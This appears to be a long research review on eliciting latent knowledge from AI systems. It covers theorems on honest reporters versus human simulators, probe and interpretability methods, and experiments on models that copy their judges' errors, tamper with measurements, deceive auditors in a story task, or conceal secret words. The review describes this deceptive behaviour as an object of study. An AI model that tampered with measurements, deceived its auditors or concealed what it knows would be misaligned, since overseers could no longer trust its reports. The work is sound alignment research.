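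Several of the earlier proposals try to create a known tendency by penalizing computation or description length, using interventions by the reporter, or checking the usual explanation for a forecast. None of these strategies is indifferent, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. But a strategy can prefer the wrong reporter, as ARC's counterexamples to the penalties show.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests using interpretability methods to provide feedback. An expert who examined the AI's internal processing could reward answers that match what the AI represents, even in scenes that fool a person watching the footage. But the expert would then be the new evaluator, and Theorem 5.1 would apply again if the expert regularly misread some part of the network in a way the AI could predict.

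Theorem 5.1 doesn't assume indifference, so it still applies if there is a tendency towards honesty. When the labels contain learnable mistakes, every agent with the highest reward is dishonest, so that tendency can't favor an honest one among them. To avoid this, developers would have to remove the mistakes, make them unpredictable to the AI, change what the reward measures, or accept an agent that scores below the maximum.

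All three theorems assume that the human and the AI share the same variables, so the AI can answer a question about Y by looking up Y. This makes the two negative results more worrying, because a simulator can win even when nobody has to find a map. The positive result depends more heavily on the assumption, and Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be if nothing in the AI's model corresponded to Y.

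### Interpretations that make the answers true

Suppose training could somehow exclude simulators, so that every reporter answered by translating the predictor's internal state. Someone would still have to specify which translation is right, and true answers don't determine which one is.

Logicians distinguish a sentence from its interpretation, which assigns a thing to each name and a set of things to each predicate. "The diamond is in the vault" is true under an interpretation if the thing assigned to "the diamond" belongs to the set assigned to "in the vault". Truth in this sense, called model-theoretic truth, is easy to achieve, because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic has some interpretation under which they are all true. The things in that interpretation can be numbers or the internal states of a large enough network instead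 of diamonds and vaults.

A translator between two human languages can check the result with speakers of both, but when people train a reporter, all the feedback comes from the human side. If training checks only that the human's answers come out true, it can produce any interpretation of the predictor that makes them true.

Some wrong interpretations are harmless because they never change the reporter's answers. For example, "the diamond" could refer to the AI's representation of an egg, as long as "in the vault" applied to the egg exactly when the real diamond was in the vault. The dangerous interpretations agree with the right one only on the training scenes.

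Such interpretations are easy to construct. Suppose the predictor has 20 binary quantities that vary at random and are unrelated to the diamond. They have about a million possible settings, so there is a 99.5 per cent chance that no setting occurs twice in 100 training days. A table can then map each day's setting to the answer the human gave, right or wrong. Under this interpretation, every training answer is true, but the next day's answer is arbitrary.

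More training days and a preference for short descriptions would eliminate most tables like this, but not the interpretation of "the diamond is in the vault" as "the camera shows a diamond". That interpretation is very short and fits every answer that people give from the footage. In the small vault, the human simulator is therefore a translator that gives the sentence the wrong meaning. In a more complicated case, a reporter could first work out what the human would answer, then look for an interpretation of the predictor that makes this answer true. It would technically be translating, but it would repeat all the human's mistakes.

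### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about when a physical system carries out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall the triviality arguments of Hilary Putnam and John Searle. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, almost any object carries out almost any computation. Many people assumed that also requiring the mapping to preserve causes and effects would solve the problem.

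Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it doesn't. They study tests of whether a neural network implements an algorithm, such as a procedure for checking whether two pairs of objects match. The tester uses an alignment map, a reversible function that redescribes the activations in each layer of the network as a new set of coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for a variable in the algorithm. A test then goes as follows:

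1. Run the network on two inputs and apply the alignment map to both sets of activations.
2. Copy the coordinates for the chosen variable from the second run into the first.
3. Reverse the map to get a new set of activations, and let the network finish its calculation from there.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

The share of tests in which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the alignment map, a perfect score is possible for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

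- There are at most as many possible inputs as whole numbers, which is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the correct output for every input, as the algorithm does.

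The proof constructs a map that performs the algorithm's computation itself. Since the activations identify the input, the map can store the whole input in every coordinate, and the tester can calculate any variable of the algorithm from any coordinate. Copying a coordinate from another run creates a combination of coordinates that never occurs when the network runs normally. The map can send each such combination back to any unused activations, so the proof picks activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. There are always enough of these activations to keep the map reversible.

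In the vault example, suppose a large network predicts the camera image from the diamond's position and the screen. One algorithm calculates whether the diamond is present and whether a screen is up, and shows a diamond if either is true. A second algorithm replaces "the diamond is present" with "the diamond is present and no screen is up". Both produce the same image in every case. If the network meets the conditions, each algorithm has an alignment map with a perfect score, so we can't tell from the score which of the two quantities the network represents.

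*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that constructive abstraction uses separate groups of variables because exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself locate a variable in the low-level model. But here every coordinate contains the whole input, so the separate groups all contain the same information.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The proof shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps to see whether they could find one. They compared linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations, with non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks.

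One task was to decide whether the vectors in two pairs were either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. On a small trained network, linear maps matched the obvious algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer. But they also scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50 per cent.

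Another task used Pythia, a family of language models. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and did so with 100 per cent accuracy before the models had any training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

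Not every map was learnable. For an algorithm that only stores the first vector and does everything else in one step, all the maps stayed near 50 per cent accuracy. When trained on 1.28 million examples, the non-linear map got no more than 55 per cent of those same examples right. When trained on only 1,000, it got over 99 per cent of them right, probably by memorising them.

The clearest evidence comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use a known algorithm. The task had three pairs of vectors, and the answer was "yes" if the vectors in the middle pair matched and those in at least one outer pair did too. One algorithm checks, for each outer pair, whether both it and the middle pair match, then combines the two results with "or". The other checks whether either outer pair matches, then combines that result with the middle pair's using "and". The scores below are for the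 layer where training had placed the algorithm's variables.

| Algorithm the network learned | Linear map, "or" last | Linear map, "and" last | Non-linear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "or" last | about 100% | about 75% | almost 100% |
| "and" last | about 65% | about 100% | about 100% |

The linear maps singled out the right algorithm both times, while both algorithms passed the test with non-linear maps. The non-linear representation dilemma is that a tester who allows only linear maps has to assume that the network represents things linearly, while one who allows any map learns almost nothing from a perfect score. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise.

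### Limits on the map and tests on new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some map can align with it, because the map lets a tester control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces, and we explain this by a general ability to compare relations. The child should then be able to do the same with arrows. A map must also work in new cases, and is more likely to if the variables it finds are ones the network itself uses.

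The experiments with language models support this reply. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did fairly well. The earlier success on untrained models therefore seems to have depended on testing with the same names used in training.

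If the tester allows only linear maps, the reply assumes that the AI in the vault example represents the diamond's presence linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers have found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks. A predictor could also represent what people will believe linearly and the diamond's true position non-linearly. A linear test would then accept the human simulator and reject the direct translator.

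Linear maps can also pass by accident. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" for singular and plural subjects, with an added neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but affects nothing. Suppose the neuron holds −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", while another direction in the activations holds −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural and controls the verb. A tester copies the value along a line halfway between the two directions from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. This raises both quantities by 1, so the number value goes from −0.5 to +0.5 and the verb changes from "is" to "are".

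The test seems to show that the subject's gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues call this result a parasite feature. They found real examples in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. Their definition requires the two directions to work independently in the model, and they admit that this independence is hard to define.

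New cases are also useful only if someone knows the right answers. Suppose the vault's predictor has an internal quantity that becomes the camera image one step later. A reporter uses this quantity to report whether the diamond is present, and always reports no tampering. If the tester copies the quantity from a day without a diamond into a day with one, the image goes blank, just as the human's model predicts when nobody has tampered. The reporter would pass this test on any number of new days without a screen, using the simplest possible map. Testers could expose it by putting up a screen themselves and repeating the test, because the human's model then predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond. But they can do this only for kinds of tampering they have thought of.

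## Whether trained systems copy the judge or track the truth

The theorems do not predict which kind of reporter will result from training. Experiments can help if the researchers know the right answers and the judge gets some of them wrong. In one kind of experiment, researchers train a system on the judge's answers and check whether it repeats the judge's mistakes. In another, they train a second component to read the system's internal state, then check whether that component reports the state or guesses from context.

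### Students of a weaker model

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small language model as the judge. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a much larger existing model, the student, on those labels. The tasks were answering 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, solving chess puzzles, and predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer.

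They compared each student with its judge and with a copy of the student trained on correct answers. The share of the gap that the student recovers is

(student's accuracy − judge's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − judge's accuracy).

A student that copied its judge perfectly would score 0, and one that ignored all of the judge's mistakes would score 1. When the judge was a model at about the level of GPT-2 and the student was GPT-4, the score on the language questions was typically about 0.5. Rewarding the student for confident answers, even when they contradicted the judge's label, raised the score to nearly 0.8. Scores for predicting people's preferences were much lower.

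To find out how much the students copied, Burns and colleagues measured how often student and judge agreed. If the judge is right on 70 questions in 100, a perfect student agrees with it on exactly those 70. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the judge's accuracy, so the two shared mistakes. The course of training suggests that the students copied these mistakes rather than simply finding the same questions hard. Students were often more accurate partway through training than at the end, by which time they had learned more of the judge's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share on language questions by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

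Larger students copied fewer of the judge's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This supports the view that capable models generalise to the truth. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) later found that students' agreement with the judge fell as student size increased under two improved training methods, but stayed level under plain fine-tuning. Lower agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy, because a student can also make new mistakes.

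Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake in the labels. They built simple judges that used only some of a model's internal features for a set of science questions. The students trained on these judges' labels used all the features, so they could reproduce their judges exactly. Other students learned from labels with the same number of mistakes, placed at random.

| Mistakes in the labels | What the student learned |
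|---|---|
| Predictable from the student's features | The judge's answers, with little gain in accuracy |
| Random | Answers much more accurate than the labels |
| Predictable mistakes with random ones added | Answers about as accurate as the judge's before the random mistakes |

Random mistakes averaged out but predictable ones did not, which fits the distinction Friedl and colleagues draw between noisy and learnable mistakes. This is discouraging for the vault case, because a screen fools people in a predictable way.

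A student that gives wrong answers may still represent the right ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's activations. Probes trained on correct answers were right 72 per cent of the time on students before fine-tuning and 78 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on flawed labels. Fine-tuning a student on correct answers gave 82 per cent. Training on flawed labels therefore made correct answers easier to extract from the student's activations, although the probe itself needed correct answers for training.

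### Telling the student about its judge

Those students received no information about the judge behind each label. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds a description of the judge to each training prompt and tests whether that helps.

In its political task, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained on one-sided articles. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts that approached a topic from opposite sides, and another language model judged whether the two replies were even-handed. Training with descriptions in the prompts produced even-handed replies to 64.8 per cent of the pairs, compared with 49.8 per cent without descriptions and 49.4 per cent with descriptions shuffled among the articles. The extra words in the prompt were therefore not enough on their own. The original model scored 82.0 per cent before this training, so the descriptions undid only some of the damage from the biased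 articles. The grader came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the articles, and may have favoured a familiar style.

The gain on the addition task was larger but less reliable. Before training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters accepted 47.4 per cent of users' wrong sums. Training without descriptions left this at 47.9 per cent, and training with shuffled descriptions left it at 47.6. With correct descriptions it fell to 21.6 per cent on average, but only six of the nine training runs learned to use the description. The other three went on agreeing with the user much as before. Anyone can spot the failed runs by checking one-digit sums, but an owner who can't check what happened behind the screen would not know which kind of run had produced the reporter.

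### Diamonds in a computer program

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the SmartVault into a set of short computer programs. Each begins with a list, the vault, that contains an object called Diamond. A protector and then a robber run lines of code that may change the list. The program then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the protector rewrites the shine and description measurements to give the expected result, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. The paper calls such a case a fake positive.

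The training set has 5,000 trusted programs without tampering, where the measurements match the truth. It also has 20,000 untrusted programs, of which 10 per cent are fake positives and 40 per cent are real positives, with no labels to tell them apart during training. A language model first learns to predict the measurements, and various methods are then applied to turn it into a detector for the diamond itself. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The baselines fine-tune the model on the trusted programs or on all the measurements. A detector trained on the true labels provides an upper bound.

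One method uses cases where tampering partly failed. If the measurements disagree, someone has probably tampered with some of them and missed the others. A probe is trained to recognise signs of this in the model's activations, then applied to programs where every measurement indicates a diamond. This probe and three other methods beat the baselines on those programs. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that all four methods fall well below the ceiling, but in their summary of results they write that the methods come close to it.

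The other datasets were harder. In one, an AI in a story has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. The probe for botched tampering again did best but was far below the ceiling, and some methods scored below 0.5. Training on simple trusted stories had led those detectors to score fake successes above real ones. In another, the detector had to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests, and no method improved much on the baselines.

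These results show that training on cases without tampering sometimes produces a detector of good measurements rather than good outcomes. They are less informative about a capable tamperer, because people wrote the diamond tampering by hand instead of having an AI search for it. The best method also needs failed tampering attempts to learn from, and there would be none if the tamperer never failed.

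### Alice, who is right, and Bob, who is wrong

A low score on those benchmarks may mean that the method failed, or that the model learned only to predict measurements and never worked out where the diamond was. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by teaching each model both the truth and the mistake.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a systematic error when it names Bob. In one set, Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and in another he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

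Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts alone. A probe could fit this training data equally well by giving the true answer or by giving the answer that the model is about to output for the person named. These two rules correspond to the direct translator and the human simulator, and only Bob's prompts can distinguish them.

In the most demanding test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. When training was not limited to easy questions, the figure was 89 per cent.

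The models still represented the correct answer when answering as Bob. A probe trained on the final layer with correct labels scored 0.862 at recovering that answer on Bob's prompts, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. This supports the hope that a simple map from the model's state to the truth exists and that ordinary training can find it.

But the result depended on which layer the probe was on. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, including its mistakes. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as at any other layer. Some probes with random weights also separated true from false reasonably well once the researchers had settled which end of the scale meant "true", so one good score is weak evidence that a probe has found what the model knows.

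The set-up also favours the probes. Each model learned Alice's correct answers in the same training as Bob's errors, so working out the truth was useful during training. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of only a small added set, the best method's share of the gap fell from 76 to 69 per cent on the models they compared. They also built an anomaly detector that distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95, though Johnston and colleagues' later tests of such detectors gave mixed results.

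### Probes that find someone's opinion

Supervised probes need correct answers, which people lack in just the cases that matter. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) had proposed a probe that needs none, called contrast-consistent search. It takes each question twice, once with "yes" added and once with "no", and looks for a direction in the activations that behaves like a probability. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's values for the two versions, training minimises

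(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions meets these conditions perfectly. If h is 1 when a question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, then setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. The property could be the true answer or what a particular person would say, so this kind of consistency can't distinguish a translator from a simulator.

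Their experiments tested which property such probes find. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews followed by a sentence saying that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. They chose Alice's opinion at random, so it matched the review only half the time. The probes classified the reviews well without the sentence about Alice, but with it they predicted her opinion accurately and did no better than chance on the reviews. Similarly, when a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", was added to each prompt, many of the probes learned to detect the word.

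The prompt had described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, which made her opinion especially prominent. In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. In earlier examples, she named each text's topic correctly, except that she mislabeled texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

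Plots of the activations showed four groups, divided by topic and by Alice's answer. The film reviews also separated by Alice's opinion and, within each opinion, by the review's own sentiment. These results and the quirky models are evidence that language models can represent what someone believes alongside what is true. Farquhar and colleagues warn that there is a simpler explanation for the film reviews. The probe may have detected only whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the word attributed to Alice, rather than anyone's beliefs.

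Mallen and colleagues tested the same kind of probe and found that it rarely followed Bob when trained only on Alice's easy questions. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap on Bob's hard questions with that training, but 15 per cent when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. The difference would make sense if these probes find whatever varies most prominently, because on Alice's prompts nobody's opinion departs from the truth and there is no competing opinion to find. A vault owner who trained such a probe on all the available footage would be in the second, less favourable position, because what the camera shows would vary most prominently.

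### Putting activations into words

A probe gives one number for one question. Researchers have since trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. These verbalisers could in principle answer any question about what a model represents.

Verbalisers could also score well through text inversion, which means working out from the activations what text the model was reading, then answering from that text and their own general knowledge. This is very close to what a human simulator does, with text in place of footage. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that this possibility makes verbalisers hard to evaluate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes the related criticism that verbalisers trained on questions mix what they read with what they already know.

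In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested how well guessing works on questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. They compared verbalisers with the same language model given only the text. With a Llama model, a trained verbaliser and the text-only model both averaged 64 per cent. With a Ministral model, the verbaliser averaged 61 per cent and the text-only model 68. High scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence that a verbaliser has read anything beyond the text.

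### The same text with different knowledge behind it

An experimenter can separate reading from guessing by keeping the text fixed and changing the facts the target model is trained on. Li and colleagues did this by fine-tuning target models on biographies of invented people, which gave each person a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. The verbaliser had no access to the biographies. It received the target model's activations from a prompt about a person and had to supply the attribute.

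Li and colleagues used three versions of the biographies. In the first, the facts fitted what people might guess from the name. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people, and in the third they used made-up facts. The table gives the accuracy for the person's country.

| Facts the target model learned | Text only | Trained verbaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 36% | 72% |
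| Shuffled among the people | 2% | 3% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% |

The verbaliser's advantage in the first row may come from its training to give short answers, since the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens of a reply. In the second row, its answers matched the original, more stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones, even though the target had learned the shuffled ones, so the verbaliser was describing people based on their names.

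Li and colleagues also reversed the test by teaching the made-up facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser would have had nothing to report, but this one gave the made-up answer between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses could explain part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, got better results with broader training. Their oracles learned from about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, classification tasks, and predicting the words before or after a set of activations. They trained each oracle on the original model, then used it unchanged on copies that had been given a secret through separate training.

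One test used 20 copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The prompts didn't contain the word, and an oracle that always guessed the same word would be right about 5 per cent of the time. The oracle named the correct word 21 per cent of the time, while the best earlier tool for reading activations did so 4 per cent of the time. In another test, models followed a secret rule that appeared in the prompt only in encoded form. The oracle scored 59 per cent on this test, and the best earlier tool scored 52 per cent.

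Karvonen and colleagues also ran the shuffled-biography test on their own version of the data. The oracles for three open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a model without the training. For Claude Haiku 3.5 the figure was 35 per cent, although more varied training made no clear difference there. So oracles can sometimes report information that a model has learned and the text doesn't reveal. But they miss most of it, since the target models answered over 80 per cent of such questions correctly when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues add that the oracles often guess wrongly without indicating uncertainty.

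Reading activations isn't always the best way to uncover a secret, either. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built models that keep secrets, and had the most success uncovering them by writing the start of a reply and letting the model finish it. This works on a model that can reveal the secret in its text, so it would be less useful for a predictor that outputs only footage.

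Later work has focused on secrets of this kind. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that they are the only case in which a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 models trained to conceal a word and found that descriptions of their activations contained the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the text. If the text contained hints, though, a verbaliser could have guessed the word from them.

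### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

The descriptions in that test came from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to know what the activation means. The rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

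ARC had rejected a similar reward because a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that nothing in the reconstruction objective ties a description to its ordinary meaning. They keep the descriptions readable by first training both models on summaries of ordinary text and penalising the describer if its wording drifts. The descriptions usually get the general theme right but still contain false details. For a passage about a dynasty, one might name a king whom the passage never mentions.

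One experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes close to Demski's proposal of intervening through the reporter. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and edited related words to match. They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the second line stopped ending in "rabbit" and most often ended in "mouse" or "house", although the edit succeeded only about half the time.

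The text stayed the same, so the edit changed the model's plan and not its evidence. This is good evidence that the description had picked out something that influences the output. However, a planned rhyme soon appears in the model's output, where the effect of the edit can be checked. The corresponding test for the vault would change "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone" while keeping the predicted footage the same, and there might be no later output that shows whether the edit had changed the right thing.

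Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases where a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so, which they could not check directly. Descriptions mentioned such suspicions more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made a test more realistic. A faithful reading would show this pattern, but so would a guess from the text, because the text changed along with the model's presumed suspicion.

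### When nobody knows the answer

The results support both sides, depending on the conditions. Some large students copied fewer errors and some probes were unaffected by Bob, which supports the view that models generalise to the truth. Other students learned predictable errors, some probes found Alice's opinion, and some verbalisers based their answers on a person's name, all of which supports the opposing view. Activation oracles can recover information that isn't in the text, though not reliably, and describing the evaluator improved results, which shows that a known bias can be reduced. Across these studies, copying was most common where the judge's opinion was easy to predict or conspicuous in the data.

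Both conditions may become more common as AI improves. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. Their student models had no particular training in predicting small language models, so copying may have been unusually hard in their experiments. The students had also been trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included questions like those in the tests, with good answers. An AI that knows more than any person could not have learned that extra knowledge from human answers.

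An experiment on images addressed the second concern. The student was a vision model that had learned from pictures without any labels, and the judge was an older image classifier that was right 56.6 per cent of the time. Trained on the judge's labels, the student reached 64.2 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent when trained on correct labels. So a model can surpass its judge even on a task for which it had seen no answers before the judge's. However, people know what is in these pictures, and none of the pictures were designed to fool the judge.

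Training only on questions that people can answer correctly also has limits. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before the training, and sometimes slightly worse, even though the labels contained no errors for them to copy.

Researchers also used known answers to choose and develop their methods. Roger and colleagues used the true labels to decide which techniques to feature. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret and kept the one that did better on a validation set. Burns and colleagues checked their results against the truth many times while developing their methods, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. These are reasonable ways to do research, but an owner who can't find out whether the diamond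 is there can't use known answers to choose between a middle-layer probe and a late-layer probe that disagree.

Tests on known facts are therefore better at ruling reporters out than at approving them. If a reporter repeats a judge's error on a question people can check, it imitates at least some judges. Avoiding the error means only that it passed for that judge and that kind of mistake, and experimenters can only test for mistakes they recognise.
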